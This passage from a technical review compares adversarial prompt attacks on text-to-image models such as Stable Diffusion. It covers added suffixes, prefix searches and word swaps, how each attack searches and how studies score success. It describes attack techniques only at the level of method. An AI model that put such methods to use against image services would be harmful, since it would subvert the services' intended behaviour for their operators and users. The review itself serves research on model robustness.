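|---|---|---|---|
| Noun | sock to chair | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| Proper noun | Halloween to Chinese (costume) | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Adjective | blue to pink | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Verb | walking to lying | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Numeral | two to six | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Adverb | happily to angrily | 0.03 | 0.01 |

These figures are the share of pairs for which at least one of five runs succeeded, so the 0.65 for nouns isn't comparable with Shahgir and colleagues' 26.4 per cent. With 100 pairs per type, based on only 20 different captions, the small difference between verbs and numerals means little, but the difference between nouns and adverbs is far too large to dismiss.

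Barring the target word weakens the attack but doesn't stop it. When Shahgir and colleagues barred "castle", the search used "palace", "chateau" or "fort", or assembled the word from smaller pieces, and they found the attack just as effective. Shahariar and colleagues also barred the pieces, which may explain why their success rates fell.

For numerals, the main obstacle is probably the image generator. Stable Diffusion struggles to count, and a request for five birds can produce three, four or more than five. An attack can't reliably produce a given number of objects if a plain request doesn't. Two people examined the attacked images for 15 numeral pairs and found that 20 per cent matched the source number and 13 per cent matched the target number, so most showed neither.

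Adverbs have a different problem because many of them barely affect the image. A bench "beautifully shaded by a tree" looks much the same as one "partly shaded by a tree". The automatic scoring may make this worse because it requires the image's CLIP scores for the two sentences to differ by a fixed margin, which Shahariar and colleagues took from the earlier work on nouns. Even a perfect picture of a partly shaded bench might not reach that margin. A useful control would be to generate images from the target sentences without an attack and score them by the same rule.

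Shahariar and colleagues propose another explanation, based on a t-SNE map of the text embeddings. On the map, the source and target sentences are clearly separated for nouns, proper nouns and adjectives, but close together or overlapping for the other word types. They argue that such a small gap makes the search harder.

The gap between the two sentences' embeddings limits how high the score can go. Because the score is x̂ · (t̂ − ŝ), its maximum is the length of t̂ − ŝ, which is √(2 − 2cos(t, s)). The maximum is 0.28 when the sentences have a similarity of 0.96, and 0.10 when they have a similarity of 0.995. But the search only compares candidates with each other, and dividing every score by three would leave their order unchanged. A small gap is more likely to matter because the encoder's output then gives the image generator little with which to distinguish the two sentences.

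### Critical tokens

Shahariar and colleagues also examined the successful suffixes for the reason. They call a token critical if removing it makes the attack fail. To find these tokens, they replaced every combination of suffix tokens with the end-of-text token, generated an image for each combination and used BLIP to check whether the image still matched the target. A ten-token suffix has 1,023 such combinations.

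Successful suffixes had an average of 7.8 critical tokens out of ten for nouns, 7.9 for adjectives, 8.2 for proper nouns and verbs, 8.6 for numerals and 9.0 for adverbs. When the target word was barred, the averages ranged from 8.9 to 10.0. Shahariar and colleagues conclude that some word types are harder to attack because the search has to find more critical tokens.

It is not entirely clear what Shahariar and colleagues counted. They define critical tokens as the smallest combination whose replacement makes the attack fail. By that definition, 7.8 critical tokens would mean that a suffix usually survives the replacement of any six or seven tokens, so a high number would indicate robustness. Replacing only some of the critical tokens would then leave the attack intact. But when they averaged over all combinations of critical tokens, the success rate for nouns fell to 0.195. This fits the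 simpler definition better, with most of the ten tokens contributing something that the others can't replace.

Even so, the number of critical tokens is a poor explanation for the differences between word types. Adjectives need almost as many as nouns but succeed less than half as often. When the target word is barred, nouns need an average of 8.9, more than verbs need when any token is allowed, yet nouns still succeed in 51 per cent of pairs and verbs in 15 per cent. The averages also come only from successful attacks, and adverbs had only three. A difficult target may require more critical tokens, so the higher count may be a result of the difficulty rather than its cause.

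### Blended images and reusable suffixes

A suffix often adds the new attribute without removing the old one, which Shahariar and colleagues call content fusion. An attack that tries to turn a car into a motorcycle can produce an image with both, and a white swan can become only partly black. They saw less fusion in the word types that were harder to attack, and they suggest that having few critical tokens makes blending easier.

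A simpler explanation is that some things can appear together in an image and others can't. A car and a motorcycle can share a street, but a person can't stand and lie down at once. The image generator therefore has to remove the original action to replace a verb, while it can start replacing a noun by adding an object. The fact that objects can appear together also explains some of the failures in Shahgir and colleagues' experiments, where a prompt for a backpack in a forest sometimes produced both the backpack and the cabin.

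Suffixes also work on prompts they weren't optimised for. One suffix for "motorcycle" worked on "a big plane gets ready to take off" and on the same sentence with "car" or "bird" in place of "plane". Another turned purple, green and yellow cups blue. Shahariar and colleagues found this across the word types, but they show only examples, and only one word of the prompt changes within each example. The motorcycle suffix also contains "motorcycle", "bike" and "cruiser", so its success with other vehicles isn't surprising.

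They also tested why reuse works by encoding the prompt and the suffix separately, so that neither could influence the other's vectors, and giving the image generator the two embeddings joined together. The image still matched the target for all the successful attacks. The suffix therefore doesn't need to interact with the prompt inside the text encoder. It carries its own description of the target, which competes with the prompt's description when the image generator uses both.

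Suffixes transferred much less well to a different text encoder. Those from version 1.5 worked on version 1.4, which uses the same encoder, but not on version 2.1. Shahgir and colleagues also found that suffixes didn't transfer between versions 1.4 and 2.1 in either direction, or to DALL-E 3. But Yang and colleagues' suffixes often worked on the other version, perhaps because their prompts contained no scene that could compete with the suffix.

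### A bias of the model or a limit of the search

Shahgir and colleagues interpret the asymmetry as a bias in the model. They argue that if an attack is powerful, its failures can be attributed to the model rather than the algorithm. But an attack that succeeds 26.4 per cent of the time isn't powerful enough to support this on its own. In the first version of their paper, they even attribute images that match neither sentence to the search getting stuck at a local maximum, a point from which no small change improves the score.

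The better evidence for a bias is that the search had the same budget in both directions. It could also have put "horse" in the suffix for the swan, and Shahgir and colleagues observed that it tends to include the target's name when nothing prevents it. The search therefore probably did not fail in all ten runs because it overlooked the obvious words. The two predictors also come from measurements without a suffix, and they separate easy tasks from hard ones on both versions.

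The number of adversarial tokens also seems to matter. Changing white to black was difficult with five tokens on version 2.1, but Shahariar and colleagues show a success for the same sentence with ten tokens on version 1.5. Two tokens were enough to turn a red panda into a car, while turning a guitar into a piano took all five. Some of the tasks that failed with five tokens might therefore succeed with eight.

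The effect of direction in noun swaps probably reflects a bias of the model, but the exact rates also depend on suffix length and the search. The results for numerals and adverbs are more clearly due to the model, because it can't count reliably and many adverbs hardly change the picture. There is too little evidence to say whether the model also explains the results for verbs and colours.

The search scores could help separate the two explanations. If the failed swan-to-horse suffixes scored as high as the successful horse-to-swan ones, relative to the maximum for that pair, the search worked but the generated images didn't reflect the embedding. If they scored much lower, the next step would be to run a longer search with more tokens. If the scores still didn't rise, the problem would probably be a limit on how a suffix can change the text embedding, which a better search couldn't overcome.

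## Attacks that generate images during the search

An attacker who can run the image generator can test a string by generating images and scoring them, instead of guessing its effect from a text embedding. Maus, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Black Box Adversarial Prompting for Foundation Models*, used this approach to find adversarial prefixes. For example, putting "turbo lhaff√" before "a picture of a mountain" makes Stable Diffusion 1.5 generate dogs.

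### Prefixes from trial and error

Maus and colleagues treat the generator as a black box. For each candidate prefix, they generate five images and pass them to ResNet18, a small image classifier. The loss for each image is

loss = −log(probability of the target category)

The search minimises the average loss over the five images. A probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6 and a probability of 0.05 gives 3.0, so the search can rank two prefixes even when neither produces a recognisable dog.

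A prefix has four tokens with 768 numbers each, so every candidate is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. The search moves this point, replaces each vector with the nearest real token and generates images from the resulting text. Maus and colleagues tried two methods for choosing the moves without a gradient. Square Attack redraws a random tenth of the numbers several times and keeps the best result. TuRBO fits a statistical model to the prompts scored so far and uses it to choose which ones to try next. It searches only inside a box around the best point so far, and the box doubles in width after a run of improvements and halves after a run of failures.

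| Task | TuRBO, narrow categories | TuRBO, broad categories | Square Attack, narrow | Square Attack, broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four tokens alone, any allowed | 18.5% | 42.0% | 1.5% | 12.7% |
| Four tokens alone, related ones barred | 58.3% | 60.0% | 8.3% | 0.0% |
| Prefix to a fixed prompt, related tokens barred | 25.0% | 37.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

A search counts as successful if ResNet18 ranks the target first for at least three of the five images. Narrow categories, such as "violin", are single classes, while broad ones, such as "lizard", combine several.

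Maus and colleagues chose the categories for the harder tasks from those where the unrestricted search had already worked. This selection makes barring related tokens seem to help, and the prefix rates probably overstate what the attack would achieve for a random category. The unrestricted search succeeded for only 18.5 per cent of 400 narrow categories, although each category's name was a single token that the search could have used.

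For each target, Maus and colleagues tried about 50,000 tokens one by one and barred every token that gave the target a probability above about 5 per cent. This ban was stricter than that of Yang and colleagues, who had removed only the 20 nearest entries in the token table. Some related tokens still got through, such as "pegasus" and "wwii" in a prefix for an aircraft and "players" in one for a ballplayer. None of these tokens produced the target alone, so the effect comes from the combination, as with "migration" and "reed" in MMP-Attack.

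The three fixed prompts asked for a picture of a dog, a mountain or the ocean, with no further detail. Maus and colleagues didn't test suffixes, so their results don't show whether a prefix benefits from changing the vectors of the words after it. They also didn't test DALL-E 2 systematically, because of the cost.

Each prefix search could try up to 10,000 prompts, which means 50,000 images, but it stopped after 3,000 prompts without progress. Maus and colleagues report 30 to 60 minutes per run on one Nvidia A100. A full search would have to generate about 14 images per second to finish within an hour, so many runs probably stopped early.

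With so many attempts, some prefixes will succeed by luck. A prefix that produces the target in 20 per cent of its images has a 6 per cent chance of producing it in at least three out of five, so a search that tries 40 such prefixes has about a 91 per cent chance of at least one "success". Generating new images from the winning prefix would correct for this, but Maus and colleagues don't mention doing so.

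### Learning which words to change

*Stable Diffusion is Unstable* (Du, Li and colleagues, NeurIPS 2023) presented Auto-attack on Text-to-image Models (ATM), a white-box attack that needs far fewer images because it can follow gradients through the whole generator. ATM did poorly as a baseline on Zhang and colleagues' targeted task, but its own goal is untargeted. It adds or replaces words in the prompt to make the requested object disappear from the image, without changing the object's name.

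For every position it may change, ATM learns a score for each word in the vocabulary. The higher a word's score, the more often ATM draws it. Drawing one word and rejecting the rest has no useful gradient, so Du and colleagues use the Gumbel-softmax relaxation:

weight of word i = exp((sᵢ + gᵢ) / τ) / Σⱼ exp((sⱼ + gⱼ) / τ)

Here sᵢ is the learned score, gᵢ is random noise and τ is a setting called the temperature. The text encoder receives the average of all the word vectors, weighted by this formula. If three words have scores plus noise of 2, 1 and 0, their weights at a temperature of 1 are 67, 24 and 9 per cent. At 0.25, the first word gets 98 per cent, so the average is close to that word's vector, but the weights still change smoothly with the scores. The noise is new for each draw, so lower-scoring words can sometimes get the largest weight.

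ATM then generates an image, and CLIP scores it against the 1,000 ImageNet categories. The margin loss is

loss = max(0, score of the requested object − highest other score + κ)

Du and colleagues set κ to 30. If an image scores 28 for "salmon" and 22 for "feather", the loss is 36. If the two scores swap, the label changes to "feather", but the loss is still 24, so the search continues in the same direction. The search would stop only if another category led "salmon" by 30 points. In the paper's plots, the CLIP scores of single images mostly lie between 12 and 30, so such a lead is practically impossible if the loss uses the same scale.

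Du and colleagues backpropagate the loss through the classifier and the image generator to update the word scores. After 100 updates, they draw 100 prompts from the learned distribution, generate an image from each, and keep the prompts whose images CLIP no longer assigns to the requested category.

Two further terms keep the new prompt readable and close to the original, and their weights give the attacker some control over the attack's strength. On long prompts, ATM succeeded 91.3 per cent of the time without these terms, but the text similarity to the original fell to 0.37. With both terms, the success rate was 81.2 per cent and the similarity was 0.84. Success rose from 68.7 per cent with 50 search steps to 81.2 per cent with 100, then fell to 67.2 per cent with 150, which Du and colleagues attribute to overfitting.

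### What counts as a success for ATM

Du and colleagues tested one short and one long prompt for each of the 1,000 categories. They also reported the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how much a set of generated images differs statistically from real photographs.

| Method | Success, short prompts | FID, short | Success, long prompts | FID, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 18.51 | – | 17.95 |
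| Random changes | 79.2% | 29.21 | 41.4% | 24.16 |
| ATM | 91.1% | 30.09 | 81.2% | 29.65 |

Random changes do almost as well as ATM on short prompts, so the search accounts for little of ATM's 91.1 per cent success rate there. The results on long prompts are much better evidence that the method works, because ATM succeeds about twice as often as random changes.

The success rule is also lenient. The success rate is the number of successful attacks divided by the 1,000 categories, but the paper doesn't state how many of a category's 100 prompts must succeed. If one is enough, many successes could be classifier errors. CLIP mislabels 16 to 23 per cent of the images from short prompts even without an attack, depending on the version.

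A second problem is that many of the short attacks just add another object, as in "a photo of a zebra and a giraffe". If the image shows both animals and CLIP labels it "giraffe", the attack counts as a success, although the model has drawn what the prompt asks for. Du and colleagues repeated the count with several classifiers and treated an attack as a failure if any of them still recognised the original object. The success rate for short prompts stayed at 91.1 per cent. This check guards against the mistakes of a single classifier, but each classifier still gives only one label per image. The success rate for long prompts rose slightly to 81.8 per cent, which is impossible if the stricter rule was applied to the same images.

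Xia and colleagues found a much smaller effect when they reran ATM as a baseline, under the name Auto-Attack. ATM barely lowered the CLIP score on short prompts and raised it from 0.318 to 0.331 on long ones.

### Why an added noun can displace the object

Du and colleagues found three patterns in the successful prompts. The first is that some objects take shape earlier in denoising than others. When "peafowl" replaced "peak" in a long description of a mountain, the image showed the bird and no mountain. The same happened when they encoded "a photo of a mountain" and "a photo of a peafowl" separately and gave the generator both embeddings, so the bird must displace the mountain inside the image generator. Du and colleagues argue that the faster object sets the outline and the slower one disappears. They measured speed by comparing the unfinished image at each step with the final one, and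 found large differences across 1,000 images. But they don't test whether the faster object usually displaces the slower one, which would require measuring the speeds for many pairs and counting the outcomes.

In the second pattern, objects with similar rough shapes merge. For example, "A silver salmon and a feather" produces a feather with the outline of a salmon. To test this, Du and colleagues ran about eight of the 50 steps with the salmon prompt and then switched to the feather prompt. The result closely resembled the image from the combined prompt. When they switched to "a magician" instead, no magician appeared. This is better evidence than they have for the first pattern because the test changes the early outline directly, but it still consists of selected examples.

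In the third pattern, the requested word has several meanings, and the added words lead the model to draw an unintended one. Adding "and a ball" to "a photo of a bat" changes the animal into a baseball bat, and a heat map shows the word "bat" linked to the wooden stick. A less obvious example is "a warthog and a traitor", which produces something like a military vehicle.

The supplement adds a fourth pattern, based on word position. In a description of clogs, replacing "footwear" near the beginning with "pistol" produces a pistol, while replacing "Dutch" near the end leaves the clogs intact. However, position may not explain the difference, because "a type of footwear" identifies the object and "Dutch" is a detail.

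### Matching a picture, or finding sentences that fail

*RIATIG*, by Liu, Wu and colleagues, starts with a sentence about one thing and rewrites it until the model produces an image similar to a target picture of something else. The black-box version uses only the images the model returns for its prompts. A genetic algorithm scores each sentence by the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the generated image and the target picture. It makes new sentences by combining high-scoring ones, introducing typos and replacing words with related ones. The attack changes the sentence itself and adds no fixed prefix or suffix.

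Liu and colleagues tested their method, RIATIG, with ten examples for each of six models, none of which was Stable Diffusion. An example succeeded if another network ranked the target's caption first among 100 captions for the generated image. Nine of the ten examples succeeded on DALL-E mini, and all ten succeeded on DALL-E 2. In a larger test on DALL-E mini, 45 of 50 examples succeeded. But RIATIG did poorly on Zhang and colleagues' task, which restricted the words it could change.

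SAGE, the method introduced in *Discovering Failure Modes of Text-guided Diffusion Models via Adversarial Search* (Liu, Kortylewski and colleagues, 2023), searches for ordinary sentences that produce the wrong image. It starts with "a photo of a cat", and a language model suggests at least 100 possible next words. SAGE optimises a free vector with gradients from the image generator, adds the suggestion closest to that vector, and repeats the process for up to ten words. When Stable Diffusion 2.1 is given one of the resulting prompts, "a photo of a cat fighting fish", 97 per cent of its images contain no cat. The model treats the last two words as the name of a fish. Version 1.5 does not make this mistake, so even a fluent addition may not work on another model.

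According to people who checked the images, the search succeeded in 59.8 per cent of attempts on version 2.1, compared with 6.4 per cent for a greedy search. These rates aren't comparable with ATM's, because here a sentence counts as a success if at least 10 per cent of its images fail.

### A tree search that generates no images

Unlike these methods, CAHS-Attack never runs the image generator during its search, although Xia and colleagues call it a black-box attack. Like QF-Attack, it lowers the similarity between the text embeddings of the original and changed prompts. It needs CLIP's text encoder but no gradients, so it is a query-free, grey-box attack.

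The search has two stages. A genetic algorithm first changes exactly three characters inside the prompt. At each step it either tries a new character in a position it has already changed, or restores the original character in one position and changes another position, so the number of edits stays at three. The second stage starts from the best edited prompts and uses a Monte Carlo tree search to add three characters to the end of the prompt.

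The tree branches at each added character. The algorithm follows the branch with the lowest average similarity so far, adds a character, and then completes the suffix at random several times. It uses the resulting scores to update the averages along the branch. Suppose three random suffixes beginning with "!" have similarities of 0.70, 0.72 and 0.40, while three beginning with "%" all have 0.58. The "%" branch has the lower average, 0.58 against 0.61, so the search continues there. But the best single suffix, at 0.40, begins with "!", and the algorithm stores it in case it finds nothing better.

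An attacker may not need a tree search to find a three-character suffix. Even with 69 distinct characters, there are only 328,509 possible suffixes, and testing them all for one edited prompt would take five and a half minutes at 1,000 strings per second. A tree search would be more useful for longer suffixes, which Xia and colleagues did not test.

By CLIP score, nearly all of the attack's effect came from the edits inside the prompt. FID gives a different picture:

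| Version | FID, short prompts | FID, long prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 18.5 | 18.0 |
| Searched suffix only | 26.7 | 16.0 |
| Three edits only | 65.6 | 29.9 |
| Three edits and three hash signs | 110.8 | 74.4 |
| Three edits and a searched suffix | 118.9 | 79.3 |

Adding a suffix to an edited prompt raises FID a lot, but adding just three hash signs produces 85 per cent of the increase on short prompts and 90 per cent on long ones. Xia and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from adapting the suffix to the prompt. Judging by their figures, though, most of it seems to come from simply adding three characters, with a modest gain from the search. It is unclear why the hash signs affect FID so much but hardly change the CLIP score on short prompts.

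The order of the stages matters more. The CLIP score on short prompts is 0.149 with the original order and 0.181 with the reverse order, in which the tree search edits the prompt and the genetic algorithm adds the suffix.

### What images add to a search, and what they cost

A search that uses generated images can find strings that a search comparing only text embeddings would reject. In one SAGE experiment, Liu and colleagues appended a single optimised vector to "a photo of a cat", and the model always drew a car. The text embedding of the result was still closer to the original prompt (similarity 0.742) than to "a photo of a car" (0.546). The vector doesn't correspond to a real token, so nobody could type it into an online service.

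Image feedback is only as reliable as the network that judges the images, because the search also selects prompts whose images the network misjudges. Liu and colleagues noticed that many of the images their classifiers rejected did contain the requested object. They added a classifier trained on outlines, which is less likely to misjudge images with unusual textures and styles. In a test on Stable Diffusion 2.1, this raised the share of failures that people confirmed from 32.5 to 77.5 per cent. Maus and colleagues used ResNet18 alone, both to guide the search and to count successes.

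The number of images an attack must generate depends heavily on its access to the model. ATM generates 100 images during the search and another 100 to test its candidates, while a black-box prefix search can need 50,000. ATM needs fewer because it uses gradients, which require access to the full model and a lot of memory. Backpropagating through every denoising step also shrinks the gradients, so SAGE takes them from a single step when it searches for words.

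For a commercial service, the number of requests may be the tighter limit. DALL-E 2 gave each account only 15 free credits, so RIATIG searched on a public imitation of the model and used the real service only to check the finished prompts. Its ten successes on DALL-E 2 are therefore cases of transfer from the imitation, not results of a search on the service itself. A provider that monitors its traffic would probably also notice thousands of similar, garbled requests from one account, although none of these experiments tested how soon.

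## Comparing the attacks: access, cost, strength and measurement

The attacks in the earlier sections differ in their goals and their access to the model, and each study uses its own criterion for success. This table compares them.

| Attack | Goal | Access needed | Images generated during the search | Added string | What adjusts its strength | Victim model | Success rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
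| Zhuang and colleagues, QF-Attack | Untargeted, or targeted erasure | Text encoder | None | 5 characters | Mask (erasure only) | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | None; average CLIP score |
| Yang and colleagues, MMP-Attack | Targeted replacement | CLIP text and image encoders | None | 4 tokens | Weight on the caption, barred words | 1.4 and 2.1 | Each image: a detector finds the target and not the original |
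| Zhang and colleagues | Add a chosen object or style | CLIP text and image encoders | None | 1–5 tokens, or replaced words | Length, barred words, mask (style only) | 2.1 | At least one of several images, and the average over all images |
| Shahgir and colleagues | Replace one noun, keep the scene | Text encoder | None | 5 tokens | Length, two loss weights, barred words | 2.1 and 1.4 | Each suffix: 3 of 5 images |
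| Shahariar and colleagues | Replace one word of any type | Text encoder | None | 10 tokens | Barred words | 1.5 | 4 of 7 images, best of five runs |
| Maus and colleagues | Add a chosen object | Black-box | Up to 50,000 | 4-token prefix | Barred words | 1.5 | 3 of 5 images |
| Du and colleagues, ATM | Untargeted | White-box | About 200 | Added or replaced words | Loss weights, number of steps | Stable Diffusion | The image classifier's label changes |
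| SAGE | Untargeted | White-box | Yes | Up to 10 words | Length | 2.1 and others | At least 10% of a sentence's images fail |
| RIATIG | Match a target picture | Black-box | Yes | Rewrites the sentence | – | DALL-E mini and others | The target's caption ranks first of 100 |
| Xia and colleagues, CAHS-Attack | Untargeted | Text encoder | None | 3 edits and 3 characters | – | 1.4 | None; average CLIP score and FID |

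The query-free attacks all need less access than ATM, which uses the whole model, and more than the attack by Maus and colleagues, which uses none of the model's internals. Both of those attacks have to generate images.

The query-free attacks also differ a lot in how long they search. QF-Attack's genetic algorithm ran for 50 rounds of 20 candidates, so it scored 1,000 strings. Entity swapping scores 51,200 prompts per run, and MMP-Attack takes 10,000 gradient steps. A weak result can therefore be due simply to a short search. Even the longer searches are practical on a consumer graphics card. Shahariar and colleagues needed about eight minutes per sentence pair on an Nvidia RTX 3090. Measuring the results takes more computing time. Shahgir and colleagues used around 500 hours on one graphics card for their attacks, image generation and scoring together.

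### What the strength settings control

These settings change how often the attack works, or what else changes when it succeeds, but none of them controls how much of the car disappears from a given image.

The number of added tokens has the clearest effect. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, going from one to five raised the share of successful pairs from 4.8 to 35.1 per cent. Loss weights mostly balance competing aims. ATM's weights keep the prompt readable but lower the success rate, and the preservation loss in the style attack keeps more objects but produces the new style less often. A mask selects which part of the embedding the search tries to change or protect. Zhuang and colleagues used only a threshold of 0.9 for their mask, so nobody knows whether a looser one would erase objects more reliably or just damage more of the scene.

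Banning words related to the target weakens some attacks, but the bans vary in scope. MMP-Attack bans the 20 tokens nearest to the target, while Maus and colleagues banned every related token they could find by testing the vocabulary. Shahgir and colleagues usually allowed every token, including the target's own name.

The headline success rates are hard to compare, even before accounting for differences in scoring, because the attacks have different restrictions and tasks. MMP-Attack succeeds in 81.8 per cent of images on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with its ban in place, while entity swapping succeeds for 26.4 per cent of suffixes on version 2.1 with no ban. Entity swapping has the lower rate despite having more freedom, but it starts from a full scene and has to produce the same scene with a different noun. MMP-Attack starts from "a photo of" one object and does not have to preserve anything.

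### One attack, several success rates

The rule for counting an attack as successful can by itself greatly change the reported success rate. The table shows the rate under each rule, assuming that the images generated with a suffix each have the same independent chance of showing the target.

| Rule | Chance per image 20% | Chance per image 40% | Chance per image 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all images | 20% | 40% | 60% |
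| At least 3 of 5 images | 6% | 32% | 68% |
| At least 4 of 7 images | 3% | 29% | 71% |
| At least 4 of 7 images, best of five equally good suffixes | 16% | 82% | over 99% |
| At least 1 of 10 images | 89% | 99% | over 99% |

Under a majority rule, a suffix that works most of the time scores high and one that works only occasionally scores low. A rule that requires only one successful image in ten hardly distinguishes between the three suffixes.

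The two studies of word swaps report very different success rates because one uses best-of-five scoring. Shahgir and colleagues count every suffix separately and get 26.4 per cent. Shahariar and colleagues run the search five times for each pair of sentences and count the pair as a success if any run succeeds, which gives 65 per cent for nouns. If the runs were independent and each had a 26.4 per cent chance of success, all five would fail for 21.6 per cent of pairs (0.736⁵), and at least one would succeed for 78 per cent.

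The true figure would be lower, because some tasks are much easier than others. All ten attempts to turn a swan into a horse failed, so any five of them would have failed too. If every task either always succeeded or always failed, best-of-five scoring would leave the rate at 26.4 per cent.

Shahgir and colleagues divided their 100 hand-written tasks into four groups, with average success rates of 60.0, 17.1, 17.4 and 4.7 per cent. Applying the same calculation to each group and combining the results gives a more realistic estimate of 64 per cent, very close to the 65 per cent for nouns in the later study. Differences within the groups would lower the estimate a little further.

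The two attacks may differ in strength despite the match, because the later study used ten tokens instead of five, a different version of Stable Diffusion and a different judge. Each of its 65 successful noun pairs had between one and five successful runs, so between 65 and 325 of the 500 runs (13 to 65 per cent) succeeded. The later attack could therefore have been weaker or stronger per suffix than the earlier one.

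The appropriate scoring rule depends on whether the attacker can check the generated images. An attacker who can generate images after the search can try five suffixes and keep the one that works, so best-of-five scoring describes their chances well. If the attacker has to send one string without checking it, the success rate per suffix or per image is the relevant figure.

QF-Attack sets no criterion for a successful attack and instead reports the average CLIP score, which fell from 0.277 to 0.203. Many different success rates could produce that average, but the standard deviations that Zhuang and colleagues report narrow the range. These were 0.022 without an attack and 0.042 with the genetic algorithm. If 58 per cent of the scores had fallen to 0.150 and the rest had stayed at 0.277, the standard deviation would have been at least 0.063, which is too high. If 96 per cent had fallen to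 0.200, it would have been about 0.027, which is too low, assuming that each group varied as much as the unattacked images. On that assumption, the published numbers fit best if about four-fifths of the images changed. This estimate is rough because attacked images may vary more than ordinary ones, and the paper may have calculated the deviations from averages per prompt, which would hide some of the variation.

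### Comparisons within one study

Running several attacks under the same rule avoids most of these problems. Yang and colleagues did this for targeted replacement and Xia and colleagues did it for untargeted attacks, but both groups compared their own method with baselines they set up themselves.

Some baseline figures from Xia and colleagues also look odd. Without an attack, they report an FID (the statistical distance from real photographs) of 18.510 for short prompts and 17.950 for long ones. For ATM on short prompts, they report 30.092. Du and colleagues had already published 18.51, 17.95 and 30.09 for these cases. A fresh set of 50,000 images would be unlikely to reproduce all three to the second decimal, so the figures probably come from the earlier paper or from the same images. But for ATM on long prompts, the original paper reports 29.65 and the rerun reports 16.337. The rerun is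 therefore weak evidence against ATM on long prompts. The QF-Attack results don't have this problem, since Du and colleagues published none that Xia and colleagues could have reused.

FID is a doubtful measure of an attack's success. On long prompts, all four baselines have a lower FID (between 15.8 and 16.6) than the unattacked prompts (17.95), which would mean that the attacks made the images more like real photographs. This can happen because FID compares one collection of images with another and doesn't measure whether each image shows what its prompt asked for.

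The survey by Zhang and colleagues describes another measure that works on collections. Gao and colleagues, who attack prompts with typos and similar changes, compare a set of images from the original prompt with a set from the altered one:

discrepancy = average similarity within the original set + average similarity within the altered set − 2 × average similarity between the sets

If images within each set have an average similarity of 0.8 and images from different sets have 0.5, the discrepancy is 0.8 + 0.8 − 2 × 0.5, or 0.6. The discrepancy is about zero if the prompt change makes no difference. This measure needs no caption or list of objects, and it allows for the variation that ordinary prompts produce. But a change in lighting can raise it as easily as a missing car can.

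### How well the judges agree with people

Most of these studies use CLIP both to find the strings and to grade the images. This overlap is most serious when the search optimises the grade itself. ATM does this by following gradients through CLIP's classification of a generated image, so it can produce an image that still shows a salmon but that CLIP labels a feather.

QF-Attack carries less of this risk. Its search never generates an image, and Zhuang and colleagues scored each finished image against the original prompt, without the added characters, so the string could affect the score only through the image. However, the search and the scoring both use CLIP, so they can share a weakness. If CLIP encodes two descriptions almost identically, the image generator receives nearly the same vectors for both, and the CLIP score may not distinguish which one the image shows.

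An average CLIP score can also miss occasional changes. As part of the WALL-E check, Zhuang and colleagues added "-E" to a prompt that ended in "brick wall". This sometimes produced a robot, but the average score over ten images fell only from 0.293 to 0.285. The five characters their search found lowered it to 0.217.

Shahgir and colleagues compared several automatic judges with human labels. Three volunteers looked at 200 randomly chosen images and decided whether each one matched the source sentence, the target sentence, both or neither. The majority vote counted as the correct answer. The automatic judges then assigned each image to one of three classes: target only, source only, or anything else.

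| Judge | Accuracy, three classes | Accuracy, success or failure |
|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| CLIP | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| CLIP, higher resolution | 0.60 | 0.68 |

InstructBLIP and LLaVA-1.5 are language models that also accept images. Shahgir and colleagues asked them whether the image matched each caption, yes or no. CLIP gives only a similarity score, so it needs a threshold to decide whether an image matches, and they chose the threshold that gave CLIP its best results. If they chose it on the same 200 images, which seems likely, CLIP would probably do slightly worse on new ones.

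A judge with an accuracy of 0.70 can badly distort a success rate. Suppose it is right 70 per cent of the time for successful and failed images alike. An attack that never works would then have a measured success rate of 30 per cent. Two attacks that succeed in 10 and 40 per cent of images would measure 34 and 46 per cent, which shrinks the gap between them from 30 percentage points to 12. The judge's real errors may not be this evenly balanced, and the paper doesn't report false successes and false failures separately.

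The volunteers did not always agree with each other either. Cohen's kappa between pairs of volunteers ranged from 0.66 to 0.78, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Some images are ambiguous, so no judge could match the majority every time.

Shahgir and colleagues used InstructBLIP for all their later results. Shahariar and colleagues went back to CLIP, which is another reason not to compare 26.4 per cent with 65 per cent. They also asked two people to check a sample of 15 sentence pairs for each word type and decide whether at least four of the seven images for each pair matched the target.

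| Word type | Success by CLIP, 100 pairs | Success by people, 15 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Noun | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| Proper noun | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Adjective | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| Verb | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Numeral | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Adverb | 0.03 | 0.07 |

These figures are for the setting where the suffix may contain the target word. Shahariar and colleagues take the correlation of 0.988 between the two columns as support for their measure, but it comes from only six pairs of averages. It is good evidence that nouns are easier than adverbs, but weak evidence that CLIP judges individual images correctly. A measure that missed half of all successes in every category would still have a correlation of 1 with human judgments. With 15 pairs per type, the gap of 22 percentage points for nouns could also be due to chance.

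The same check exposed a measure that does not work. The semantic shift rate is supposed to express how far an attack moves the image towards the target:

shift rate = (attacked match − original match) / (target match − original match)

Each "match" is the CLIP score between an image and the prompt that produced it. Ordinary images tend to match their own prompts about equally well, so the rate's denominator, the target match minus the original match, can be close to zero. Suppose the original match is 0.28, the target match 0.29 and the attacked match 0.30. The rate is 0.02/0.01, or 2. If the target match were 0.27, the rate would be −2, although the attacked image is the same. By this measure, attacks moved adjectives further than nouns (2.09 against 1.44), even though far fewer attacks on adjectives succeeded. The measure's correlation with the human judgements was −0.13, and Shahariar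 and colleagues stopped using it for the rest of their analysis.

### What an object detector fixes

Yang and colleagues evaluated the results with an object detector that the search does not use, so the search and the evaluation do not rely on the same model. The detector also shows separately whether the original object is gone and whether the target is present, which a single CLIP score for the target cannot do.

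Their results for replacing one object with another show how much this matters:

| Suffixes | Model that generated the images | Average CLIP score for the target | Original gone and target present |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMA-Diffusion, adapted | 1.4 | 0.244 | 43.2% |
| MMP-Attack, found on 1.4 | 2.1 | 0.243 | 50.4% |
| MMP-Attack, found on 2.1 | 1.4 | 0.247 | 66.8% |

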